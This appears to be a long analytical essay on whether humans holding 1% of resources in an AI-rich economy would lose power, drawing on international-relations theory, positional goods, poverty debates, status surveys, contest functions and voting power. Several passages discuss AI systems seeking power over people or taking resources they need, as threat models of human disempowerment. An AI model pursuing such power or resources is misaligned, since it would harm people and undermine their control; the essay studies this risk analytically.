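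He adds that a benefit people receive entirely through someone else's action doesn't show that they have much power. A slaveholder may feed his slaves well, and the victor in a war may offer generous terms. So in the 1% world, it matters where people's tenfold gain comes from. If they own and control ten times as much, they can do more than before. If AI systems or their owners give them an allowance of the same size and can stop it at any time, people live better but perhaps have no more power.

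Read thinks a change can be empowering even if some people don't gain from it. Requiring everyone to gain would rule out any reform that left a dictator worse off. But he admits he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line between a gain for a few people and a gain for nearly all.

### When do states care about relative gains?

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about a similar question. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mostly about their absolute gains, and they were optimistic about cooperation. Realists thought that states also care about whether others gain more. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. His idea can be written as a formula:

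value of a deal = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

The number k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal gives state A a gain of 4 and state B a gain of 10. If k is 0, A values the deal at 4 and accepts. If k is 1, A values it at −2 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but found that it matters much less when there are more states. We can see why by imagining a state, A, that cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the other states. If only A and B make a deal, the rest gain nothing, so the more of them there are, the less B's gain raises that average.

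| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A's relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | +2.9 |

A refuses the deal if there are only two states but accepts it if there are four or more, because it then falls behind B but moves ahead of everyone else. If A refused such deals while the other states made them with each other, it would fall behind nearly all of them.

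This example treats every other state as equally important to A. If A fears one powerful neighbour in particular, that neighbour's gains count for much more than the average suggests. A would refuse the deal above if B's gain made up more than 40% of A's comparison, however many other states there were. Similarly, having many AI systems would be little comfort to people if the systems acted together as a single rival.

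Earlier writers had mostly explained the disagreement by assuming that states want different things. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead assumed that states want only absolute gains, and asked when their circumstances would make them act as if they cared about relative ones. The answer depends on how much states lose by using force.

Suppose A and B each start with 10 units, and the deal would leave A with 14 and B with 20. Suppose also that a state is certain to win a war if it is at least 40% larger than its opponent, as B would be after the deal. If B attacks, it takes A's 14 units but loses some units in the fighting.

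If B would lose 20 units by fighting a war, attacking would be a mistake, so A can safely accept the deal and keep its 14. If B would lose only 5 units by fighting, it would gain 9 overall by attacking and leave A with nothing, so A should refuse the deal and stay at 10. In both cases A wants only to end up with as much as possible. It worries about B's larger gain only when B could use that gain against it without losing much.

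Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares states' concern about relative gains with the behaviour of firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by the market it is in. On this view, concern about relative gains also needs to be explained, rather than assumed to be a fixed part of what states want.

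Miller is also sceptical of the usual argument for cooperation, which is based on two states playing the same game repeatedly. In his example, each state loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if neither does, so over three rounds cooperation reduces each state's loss from 15 to 3. But this assumes the game will continue, and if one side can eliminate the other, the promise of future cooperation no longer protects the weaker side.

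In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons states care about relative gains. That seems fair, since a state might also fear losing influence over trade rules or alliances. But Powell needs only one example to show that a state can care about relative gains in some circumstances and not in others, even if its basic wants never change.

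Powell (1996) later added that a small share of power isn't dangerous in itself. A state gains by fighting when its present share of the benefits is smaller than what it could expect from a war after subtracting its losses. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning everything and would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total by fighting, whether or not it won. It can expect about 40% from a war, so it has a reason to fight if it now has 20%, but not if it has 45%. By this logic, a group whose power is declining is most exposed when it still holds much more than it could defend.

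### Does AI gaining power mean that people lose it?

Bales considers a simple argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and whenever one party gains power, another loses it. He shows that the argument uses "power" in two different senses.

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computing are useful for almost any goal. These resources provide power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth, and patients gain years of life in which to do what they want. One party's gain is more plausibly another's loss with power-over, but the usual argument doesn't establish that AI systems will acquire power-over.

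Even power-over doesn't always disempower people. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The players are under the coach's power but aren't disempowered. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and in that case somebody does lose, because domination requires someone to be dominated. He still avoids calling it "zero-sum", because that would require a common unit for measuring the dominator's gain and the dominated person's loss, and there may not be one.

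Better arguments exist for the same conclusion, but they need more assumptions. AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this may require the systems' abilities to fall within a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to control people but not so capable that people are neither useful nor threatening to them. Force must also work better than trade, which it might not if people could fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. This resembles Powell's result, in which a stronger party leaves a weaker one alone when it would lose too much by fighting.

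AI systems could also disempower people without controlling anyone, by taking resources that people need. The Goldilocks zone doesn't matter in this case, because a system that people can neither help nor threaten might still have a use for their land. The risk depends on how many resources the system's goal requires. Bales contrasts an AI system whose goal is to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute with one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. The first needs few resources, while the second can always use more. He concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

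An author can also settle the question before any of this evidence comes in. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to people:

human economic power = human labour income / (human labour income + AI labour income)

By this definition, any increase in AI's fraction reduces people's fraction by the same amount. If labour incomes changed in the same proportions as resources in the 1% world, human economic power would fall from 1 to 0.01, even though people's total earnings would rise tenfold. The measure also leaves out income from property, so someone who lives comfortably on dividends alone has less economic power than someone with a badly paid job.

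In Stiefenhofer's model, wages fall towards zero, so workers lose in absolute as well as relative terms. The absolute loss follows from his assumption that wages decline exponentially as AI does more of the work, not from the definition of power. In Pascual Restrepo's model, wages hold up while labour's share of income vanishes, and Stiefenhofer's measure of power would still fall towards zero.

### Which kinds of power are relative by definition?

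A kind of power is zero-sum by definition if the amounts held by all sides must add up to a constant. Shares always add up to 100%, and so do the sides' chances of winning a war that one of them must win. The amounts of power-over or power-to that the sides hold don't have to add up to a constant.

| Kind of power | Can both sides gain at once? | What happens to people in the 1% world |
|---|---|---|
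| Share of all resources | No | It falls from 100% to 1% |
| Excess over the other side | No | It goes from +1 unit to −980 |
| Chance of winning a conflict | No | It probably falls, but resources alone don't determine by how much |
| Power-over | Yes, if each side comes to need the other more | It depends on whether AI systems or their owners still need anything from people |
| Power-to | Yes, unless both sides need the same limited thing | It rises for anything that ten times the resources can buy |

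People in the 1% world have therefore lost power by any measure that compares their resources with those of AI systems. That doesn't necessarily mean they can do less. Their power-to falls only under further conditions, for instance if AI systems want the same land, or if whoever holds the other 99% can easily take people's resources. Some of what people want is also scarce in a way growth can't fix, like the apple in Field's race. Having ten times as many resources as before doesn't help someone get these things if everyone else has a thousand times as many.

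## Which of the things people want depend on their share?

Nobody can produce more seafront, and a country that becomes a thousand times richer still has only one prime minister. Whether people in the 1% world are better off therefore depends on how much of what they want is in fixed supply.

Economists and philosophers use the term "positional goods" for things like seafront property and high office. The economist Fred Hirsch coined it in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never defined it clearly, and later writers have used it in different ways.

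### Three meanings of "positional"

Hirsch wanted to explain why economic growth kept disappointing people in rich countries. He argued that once most households had enough food, clothing and shelter, they began to want things that only a few had enjoyed before, such as a house near open country or a senior job, and growth couldn't supply these to everyone. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's examples. On this definition, a positional good is scarce, and for at least some years its supply can grow little or not at all unless its quality falls. Examples include coastline, paintings by dead masters, and things that are scarce for social reasons, such as an undiscovered holiday resort, which loses that status once enough tourists find it.

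Hirsch described what happens when more people want a good whose supply is fixed. If anyone can use it, it gets crowded. If it is for sale, the price rises until only the richest can afford it. If employers choose who gets it, as with senior jobs, candidates have to meet more and more requirements. Suppose ten people compete for three good jobs and all ten study for two extra years. There are still only three good jobs, and probably the same three people get them.

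The economist Robert Frank calls goods "positional" if their value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. A pair of headphones may sound worse to its owner after he has tried a better pair, even if nobody else knows which pair he owns. Positional goods needn't be in fixed supply, since factories can make as many headphones as people want. Some goods in fixed supply, such as homes by the sea, are hardly positional, since people want them mostly because they like the sea.

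Most philosophers follow a 2006 definition by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, under which a good is positional if its value to someone depends on how much of it they have relative to others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Tyssedal points out that all of these help people win contests, so they are competitive goods. A lawyer who would easily beat an opponent who has no lawyer may be of little use against a team of twenty lawyers. People value health mainly for its own sake, but it is also partly competitive, because healthy people have an advantage in getting jobs.

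A beach house is positional in the sense that its supply is fixed, because nobody can make more beach. But Drissen explains in *A Losing Game* that, by Brighouse and Swift's definition, it is positional only to the extent that its owner values it less when others have one too. Drissen also objects to calling all competition for positional goods zero-sum, because the loser's loss needn't equal the winner's gain.

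Tyssedal considers Hirsch's meaning the most basic, because competitive goods usually matter only when something else is in fixed supply. If there were enough good jobs for everyone, one person's degree wouldn't reduce the value of another's. This explains competition for jobs well but fits lawsuits less neatly. Courts can issue as many verdicts as people ask for, but the two sides of a case can't both win it.

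### Power and status as goods with two signs

In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, the economist Pagano thinks land and power are too different to both be called "positional". People can divide a beach equally, and each can enjoy their part more easily if the others stay away, whereas nobody can be a master without a servant. Pagano therefore uses "positional" only for goods like power and status, which one person can have in a positive amount only if somebody else has a negative amount.

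He illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe and Friday. If Robinson eats a fish, Friday gets none of it, so the fish is a private good and their amounts are + and 0. If both benefit from the same public good, the amounts are + and +. If Robinson gives Friday orders, the amounts are + and −. Some goods have different signs for different people. For example, an army may make everyone in its own country safer and everyone in a rival country less safe.

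We should therefore expect people to spend too little on public goods, since others benefit without paying, and too much on positional goods, since others lose without being compensated. Much of the effort spent on positional goods also cancels out. *Positional goods and legal orderings* (Pagano and Vatiero, 2018) describes how families in San Gimignano, a small Italian town, built about 80 towers that were no use for living in or for defence. The towers displayed each family's wealth, so a family gained an advantage only if its tower was taller than its neighbours'.

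Pagano and Vatiero also show how competition for rank can make people give up things that have nothing to do with rank. Suppose two workers can each take a safe job that pays 10 or a dangerous one that pays 12, and the danger is as bad as losing 3. If they don't care about rank, both choose the safe job, because the dangerous one is worth only 9 to them. Now suppose earning more than the other worker is worth an extra 2, and earning less is as bad as losing 2. A worker then gets 11 by taking the dangerous job if the other stays safe, but only 8 by staying safe if the other takes the dangerous job. Both take the dangerous job and end up with 9 instead of 10, and neither gains any rank.

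Pagano seems to go too far in calling power zero-sum, given Baldwin's example of trading partners who gain power over each other. But Pagano's accounting does show that nobody can have power over others unless someone is subject to it, and that someone need not be a person. If obedient AI systems took the place of servants, every villager could command a large staff without any villager having to take orders. This would help villagers who want to get things done, but not those who want influence over other villagers.

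### Sorting what people want

The table sorts some common aims by what limits them.

| What people want | What limits it | What happens in the 1% world |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, clothes, computers | The cost of making them | People can have about ten times as much |
| Scientific knowledge | The cost of discovery, since copies are almost free | People can use all published discoveries, including those others paid for |
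| Seafront or a house in the city centre | The amount of land | It depends on who owns the land and what AI systems would pay for it |
| Other people's attention | The hours in a human day | It depends on whether AI systems or their owners also compete for it |
| High office | The number of posts | It depends on who may hold them and whether money helps |
| Winning a lawsuit | Only one side can win | The chance falls if a richer opponent can buy a better case |

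How much people benefit from published knowledge depends on how much of it there is, not on their share of the world's wealth. If AI systems discover a thousand times as much as people did before and publish their results, a person with a tiny share of that wealth can use all of the discoveries. Pagano's public goods can therefore make people much more than ten times better off in some ways. People don't get this benefit if the discoverers keep their results secret or charge as much as people can pay.

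Many aims fit in more than one row. A patient needs drugs, which factories can make in any quantity, but may also want a particular surgeon or a donated kidney. A cheap AI tutor helps somebody who wants a good education for its own sake, but it doesn't improve an applicant's chances of getting into a university with 1,000 places if every other applicant has the same tutor.

The table also shows that a fixed supply doesn't by itself make people worse off. Growth doesn't change the amount of seafront, so people lose seafront only if somebody else takes or buys it.

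### What happens to prices in the 1% world

We can estimate how much this matters with a simple model. Suppose everyone, including AI systems, spends the same fraction *s* of their budget on fixed-supply goods and the rest on ordinary goods, whatever the prices (Cobb-Douglas preferences). Suppose also that people have 1% of all spending power, including income from land.

Everyone's combined budget, measured in ordinary goods, grows 1,000-fold, so spending on fixed-supply goods also grows 1,000-fold. There are no more of these goods than before, so their price rises 1,000-fold. People have only ten times as much to spend. They can therefore buy ten times as many ordinary goods but only 10/1,000, or 1%, of the fixed-supply goods they had. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, their welfare changes by a factor of

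10^(1−s) × 0.01^s = 10^(1−3s)

If people spend 10% of their budget on fixed-supply goods, the factor is 5, meaning they are as well off as if they had five times as much of everything. If they spend a third, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If they spend half, the factor is 0.32, so they would have been much better off without any of this growth.

The value of *s* for a real household isn't obvious. Rent pays for a building as well as the land under it, and builders can put more flats on the same land. But some of the price of a concert or a restaurant meal pays for a central location.

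The threshold also depends on how easily people can replace fixed-supply goods with ordinary ones. It is a third under Cobb-Douglas preferences, where the elasticity of substitution is 1. If the elasticity is 2, so that replacement is easier, people lose overall only if they started out spending more than 71% of their budget on fixed-supply goods. If it is 0.5, they lose if they started out spending more than 0.9%. Getting less of a good that takes up very little of today's budget can therefore do people a lot of harm if they need it and nothing can replace it.

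Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters little in practice if a good substitute is available, and new technology may provide one. Better transport, for example, lets people live farther from a city. But some fixed resources, such as land, are inputs to almost everything else. The model counts food as an ordinary good, which is reasonable only if people become able to grow it on much less land. If people were left with 1% of today's farmland and still depended on it, each hectare would have to feed a hundred times as many of them.

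In *Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier version of their position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn of an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable even though total output is growing. If AI systems also use these inputs more efficiently, the pressure to move resources away from human uses increases. Firms might then stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people, because people account for so little of total spending. Thinking would be cheap, so people could have endless entertainment while struggling to pay for food. In the model, this happens when *s* is high for things people can't do without.

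The danger is smaller if AI systems spend less of their budget on the fixed-supply goods that people want. If they spend a tenth as large a fraction on these goods as people do, the price rises 109-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and people keep about 9% of the goods instead of 1%. People then lose overall only if they spend more than 49% of their budget on these goods. If AI systems spend nothing on them, people keep them all. This seems plausible for sea views and tables at a favourite restaurant, since data centres don't need either. It is much less plausible for energy, and for land if AI systems use it to generate energy.

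### What changes if people keep their land?

The calculation so far assumes that people have sold or lost 99% of the land and other fixed-supply goods they had at the start. They might have sold them early, before the price rose, perhaps to AI systems that saved more than they did. Suppose instead that they had kept all of these goods, and only their share of ordinary production had fallen to 1%.

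They could then never end up worse off than they started. If they simply stayed on their land and refused every offer, they would have all the land they had before and ten times as many ordinary goods. They could do even better by selling or renting out some of it at a price that has risen 1,000-fold. Since buyers spend a fraction *s* of all income on fixed-supply goods, the owners of those goods receive that fraction, and people's share of income is

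human share = s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

| Fraction spent on fixed-supply goods | Welfare factor if people have 1% of everything | Welfare factor if people kept all fixed-supply goods | Human share of income if they kept them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 55 | 10.9% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 52 | 20.8% |
| 33% | 1.0 | 34 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 16 | 50.5% |

People who keep their land are no longer in the 1% world, because their share of income can't fall below *s*. Demand from AI systems drives up the price of land, which makes people rich if they still own it but would price them out if they had sold it. The size of the gain depends on AI systems' demand for land being as strong as people's. If it is weaker, people collect less rent but also face less competition for land.

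This is good for people as a group but not for every person. Tenants who own no land and earn ten times as much still face rents 1,000 times higher, so the formula 10^(1−3s) applies to them. Their landlords could be 34 times better off. Even owners might find it hard to stay where they are. If a tax on the market value of their land initially took 1% of their other income, the same tax rate would take all of it once land prices had risen 1,000-fold and their other income tenfold. They would have to sell or let some of the land to pay it.

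People's time is also in nearly fixed supply, and they can't sell it permanently, as they can a field. This is another way to understand Alex Imas's argument that customers will keep paying for human teachers and nurses. If everyone with an income, AI systems included, spent a tenth of it on human services, the people providing them would receive a tenth of all income however much the economy grew. But AI systems may have little use for human company, in which case most of that spending would have to come from people.

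### When falling behind makes people less able

Some goods that aren't in fixed supply can still become harder to do without as other people get richer. The economist Amartya Sen made this point in a dispute about whether poverty in rich countries is absolute (having too little to live on) or relative (having much less than others).

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, distinguishes goods from capabilities, the things people can do with those goods. Someone who owns a bicycle but can't ride it has the good but not the capability of getting around on it. Sen argues that poverty is absolute when we measure what people can do but often relative when we measure what they own, because the goods needed for the same capability vary from one society to another.

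One of his examples comes from Adam Smith. In eighteenth-century England, even a poor labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes or a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The labourer needed whatever clothing would spare him that shame, even if his neighbours' was better.

The mechanism needn't involve shame. In a town where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car can't get around as well as it could have in a poorer town. Where most households own refrigerators, shops may change in ways that make life harder for those without one. In both cases, people without these goods can do less than before, although nobody has taken anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI may eventually have a similar effect, leaving people unable to take part in some areas of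 culture without an AI system to act for them, much as they now need lawyers to deal with courts.

Mark Peacock calls people the "affluent poor" if they are well off in absolute terms but count as poor under Sen's approach because they can't take part in community life or appear in public without shame.

The sociologist Peter Townsend had gone further than Sen. He defined poverty as lacking the diets, amenities and activities that are customary in one's society, and once proposed setting the poverty line at a fixed percentage of average income. Sen objected that on a purely relative view, a gain shared by everybody hardly counts as a gain, and a disaster shared by everybody, even one like the Dutch famine of 1944–45, might not count as an increase in poverty. Sen also argued that a man who can buy only one Cadillac a day isn't poor just because his neighbours can buy two.

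Townsend's reply, *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty* (1985), blamed Sen's view on an individualism rooted in neoclassical economics. Townsend argued that society, and especially the state, "manufactures" needs while also deciding who gets the resources to meet them. A richer society keeps adding new needs even as it satisfies more of the existing ones.

Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, finds this reply inadequate because it seems to imply that new needs cancel out any gain that everyone shares. He traces the idea to Wilhelm Schulz, a nineteenth-century writer whom Karl Marx quoted. Schulz thought that if a worker's income stayed the same while national output per head rose by a third, the worker had become a third poorer (Dunn notes that Schulz may have meant a quarter). Dunn also reviews surveys from Britain, the rest of Europe, West Africa and elsewhere that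 asked people what they consider necessities. He concludes that the public thinks needs depend on how a society lives but don't rise in proportion to its average income.

Sen and Townsend's disagreement matters a lot in the 1% world. If needs grew in proportion to total output, they would grow 1,000-fold, and people with ten times their old resources could meet only 1% of them. If needs depended on what other people own, they would grow no more than tenfold, and the typical person would keep up. Smith's labourer was ashamed in front of other people, so the needs that come from shame seem to depend on what other people own. But a society builds its roads, shops and payment systems for whoever spends the most, and people wouldn't be the biggest spenders in the 1% world. Using these systems could become expensive even if nobody looked down on anyone.

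### How much do people care about rank?

People might also feel worse off simply because others have more. The best-known evidence comes from a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998. They asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases, and about half chose the lower income.

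Later surveys suggest that the result depends on who answers and how rich they are. In one quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, only 33% preferred to earn less and be ahead, but 48% did when all the incomes were four times higher, with a choice between $200,000 and $400,000. If this pattern is general, people in a much richer world would care more about rank than people do now, though comparing two questions isn't enough to establish that.

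In *Revisiting positional choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck asked a large sample of the German population to choose between relative and absolute advantages. People were most likely to prefer a relative advantage when asked about household income or their own children's IQ. It is not easy to divide goods into those people compare and those they don't. According to *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, people care about rank even for holidays and insurance, and about the absolute level even for cars and housing.

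People answering these surveys may not want to admit that they would pay to make others poorer. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this with an experiment that asked 4,934 Americans to predict what most others would choose, rather than say what they would choose themselves, and paid them a bonus for being right. The options varied in the chooser's income, the country's average income, and what others believed the chooser earned.

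On average, participants' answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to reduce average income by 1%, and 0.259% to have others think they earned 1% more. After separating the two motives, Bottan and colleagues estimate that knowing privately that one is richer than others is at most 19.3% as important as having others believe it. People differed widely, and some would have paid to make others richer. The method assumes that participants attribute their own preferences to others, but asking them directly gave a less believable result, in which the average person wanted to seem poorer than they were.

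Treating 0.164 as a constant gives a rough idea of what this implies for the 1% world. If the average income people compared themselves with rose 1,000-fold, this would be as bad as a 3.1-fold fall in their own income, so their tenfold gain would feel like a 3.2-fold gain. If they compared themselves only with other people, whose incomes had also risen tenfold, it would feel like a 6.9-fold gain. Even in the first case, people would feel worse off overall only if the constant were above a third, twice the estimate.

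This calculation goes far beyond the evidence. The incomes in the experiment ranged from $10,000 to $60,000, and the participants were thinking about other people, not machines. People might envy AI systems less than they envy their neighbours. It could also matter that an AI system's wealth doesn't make any particular person look poor to her friends, since people seem to care mostly about how others see them. Envy of ten villagers who own all the AI systems would be closer to what the experiment measured.

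Having many status hierarchies instead of one might reduce the problem further, because more people can come first. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar said he would rather be first in a poor village than second in Rome. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to break up the worst contests into competing hierarchies, make some positional goods disappear, and turn the most damaging contests for status into more useful contests for prestige. He thinks governments often do the opposite by propping up a single hierarchy.

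Suppose a town of 1,000 people has one status ranking. Only ten people can be in the top 1%. If it has a hundred rankings, for gardening, chess, local history and so on, there are 1,000 such places, enough for everyone to have one if talents differ enough. This is consistent with Pagano's rule that one person can have status only if someone else lacks it, because the same person can be admired as a gardener and ignored as a chess player. Each person only has to care most about the ranking in which they do well. This can still work even if AI systems are better at everything. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, and people still admire human champions.

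People can ignore a ranking only if little else depends on it. If wealth also decides who can live near the sea or a good school, being the best gardener in town does little to make up for being outbid. Having many contests helps even less against a richer opponent in court or in an election, because doing well elsewhere doesn't change the result.

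## How much influence does a small share buy?

The richer side in a lawsuit or an election has an advantage, but how much of one depends on how spending affects the outcome. Economists describe this with a contest function, a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from the resources each has. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) surveys the formulas researchers have used for lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, wars and political campaigns. Under some of these formulas, people who held 1% of the world's resources would have almost no chance against AI systems or their owners, while under others they would do nearly as well as a rival a hundred times richer.

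### Ratio contests

The most common formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If a side has resources x, then

chance of winning = x^r / (the sum of x^r for all sides)

The exponent r measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. If r is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, as in a raffle where somebody with 1% of the tickets wins 1% of the time. As r approaches 0, resources stop mattering and every side has the same chance. Jia and colleagues treat a low r as a sign of a noisy contest. If r is extremely high, the side with even slightly more resources wins every time.

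Suppose two sides start with equal resources, so each has a 50% chance. One then becomes ten times as rich and the other 1,000 times as rich.

| r | Chance of the side that grew tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% |

This side is ten times as rich as before in every row, but its chance of winning the contest never rises. That chance depends only on the ratio between the two sides' wealth, so if both had grown tenfold, neither would have gained.

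The value of r depends partly on who decides the winner. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which presents AI models with competing legal arguments, suggests that a model unable to evaluate the arguments should find them equally convincing. If money buys better arguments, a poor litigant would do better before a judge that can't evaluate them than before one that can.

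People can also make up for having less if their efforts are more effective. Voters might trust a human campaigner more than a machine, for instance, though AI systems could just as easily be more effective. Another version of the formula multiplies each side's x^r by a number for its effectiveness. If that number is 10 for people and 1 for their rival, people's chance in the example rises from 1% to 9% when r is 1, and from 9% to 50% when r is 0.5.

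Some contests can end without a winner, such as a patent race in which nobody manages to make the invention. Jia and colleagues describe a formula for this that adds a constant, s, to the sum at the bottom:

chance of winning = x^r / (s + the sum of x^r for all sides)

Suppose s is 1,000, r is 1, and both sides start with one unit. Each has a 0.1% chance of winning, and a stalemate is nearly certain. If one side then grows to ten units and the other to 1,000, their chances rise to 0.5% and 50%. Both are now more likely to win, which can't happen when somebody has to win. This is good for people if they want the invention and don't mind who makes it, but bad if they were relying on the stalemate, for example to stop either side from changing a law.

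### Difference contests

In a ratio contest, a side that commits no resources gets nothing if its opponent commits anything at all. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this was often unrealistic. A country that surrenders usually keeps something, because even an unopposed victor has to spend effort finding and taking the spoils. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

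chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (rival's resources − own resources)))

Here k measures how much each unit of the gap matters. If k is 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, a side with 110 units has a 60% chance of beating a side with 100. If both become ten times as rich, the gap grows from 10 units to 100, and the larger side's chance rises to 98%. In a ratio contest with r = 1, its chance would be 52% both before and after.

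A group could therefore keep 48% of all resources throughout a long boom and still lose nearly all its influence. But this assumes k stays the same as the economy grows. Ten extra soldiers may decide a fight between groups of a hundred but hardly matter in a battle between armies of a million. If k shrinks as fast as resources grow, multiplying both sides' resources by ten leaves each side's influence unchanged.

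The choice of k matters just as much when one side grows tenfold and the other 1,000-fold. If both start with one unit, they end up 990 units apart. The poorer side then has practically no chance of winning if k is 0.04, but a 27% chance if k is 0.001.

Jia and colleagues note that a logarithm turns one formula into the other. If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of fighting strength, a contest that depends on the difference in strength depends on the ratio of spending. Strongly diminishing returns to money therefore protect a side that falls behind.

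Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit battles on open ground where both armies are well informed and their weapons keep working. He expected the difference formula to suit conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor, or the victor gets tired or distracted. He thought similar conditions could apply in lawsuits and political campaigns.

He also showed that the weaker side may do best by not competing at all. In one example, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is again 0.04. The side that cares more commits about 66 units of effort. The other commits none and still gets 6.7% of the prize, which is more than it could gain by fighting once its effort is subtracted. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended this to many competitors and found that at most one of them makes any effort, unless luck plays only a small part.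 So people in the 1% world might rarely challenge AI systems or their owners even if they were dissatisfied with their influence, because they expected a challenge to take more effort than it was worth.

### Thresholds

In the contests above, people's chances get worse whenever their rival gets stronger. In some other contests, a rival's added strength stops mattering beyond a certain point, as when a program has no flaw for an attacker to find.

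Many attacks on software start with an unusual input, such as a malformed image file, that makes a program crash or misuse its memory. An attacker with a thousand times more computing power can try more inputs and will usually find more flaws. But if a mathematical proof shows that no input can make the program crash, a longer search won't find one.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The AI company worked on the proofs with the company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote them, and the proof-checking program Rocq confirmed them. Such proofs used to take experts years, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

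Whether people can buy protection depends here on their absolute wealth, not their share of the world's wealth. If complete protection costs five units, people with ten units can buy it even if they own only 1% of the total, but people with one unit can't, even if that unit is all the wealth in the world. AI can help people by making them richer and by making the protection cheaper.

The proofs have important limits. They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library, and only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume that each program does one thing at a time and runs on a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. EconoTimes notes that the libraries could still have other bugs. For example, a program that never crashes could still send a private file to the wrong person.

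Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that we should talk about verifying particular properties of a program, not about "verified software". Somebody still has to check that the definitions express what the programmers wanted, that the models match the real machine and operating system, and that the proof checker works. He points out that users found bugs even in famous verified systems that experts had reviewed carefully. Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list message *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in computer processors. Proofs about software did not protect against them because the processors behaved differently from the models in the proofs.

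A much stronger rival might find more of these gaps or avoid the proven code. If proofs close nine of the ten ways into a bank's computers, an attacker can put all its effort into the tenth, which might be tricking an employee into revealing a password. A threshold protects people fully only if it covers every route a rival could use.

Proofs can also protect AI systems. If owners use them to keep everyone else out, people may find those systems harder to inspect or change. So thresholds are more useful to people who want to be left alone than to people who want a say in what others do.

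### Votes and divided rivals

A small share can also give a group a lot of influence when other groups need its votes to win. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. A majority is 51 seats, so any two parties can form one, and the party with two seats has as much decision-making power as each of the others.

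The same is true if AI systems or their owners form two blocs with 49.5% of the votes each, and people have the remaining 1%. Each large bloc can win with people's support, so each has a reason to offer them something. People can't demand whatever they like, because the two large blocs could make a deal with each other. If those blocs always vote together, they have 99% of the votes and people have no power.

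A party's power in parliament can depend very little on its size. After Canada's 1972 election, the Liberals had 109 seats, the Conservatives had 107, the New Democrats had 31, and others had 17. Any two of the three largest parties could form a majority, so lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describe those three as equally powerful. The others held 6% of the seats but could never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, which made them what game theorists call dummies.

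People could easily become dummies, meaning voters who can never change the outcome. If one large bloc grew from 49.5% to 50.1%, it could win every vote alone. If the rules required a two-thirds majority, people could no longer help either bloc win. People would also have to stay united. If they split their votes evenly between the two large blocs, neither bloc would have a majority, and neither would owe people anything.

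People benefit from division among their rivals only if it leads to close votes. Suppose each bloc in the other 99% decides how to vote by tossing a coin, and a proposal passes if it gets more than half of all votes. The table shows how often people's 1% of the vote would decide the result.

| How the other 99% divides | How often people decide the result |
|---|---|
| One bloc | Never |
| Two equal blocs | 50% of votes |
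| Three equal blocs | Never |
| Four equal blocs | 38% of votes |
| 99 equal blocs | 8% of votes |

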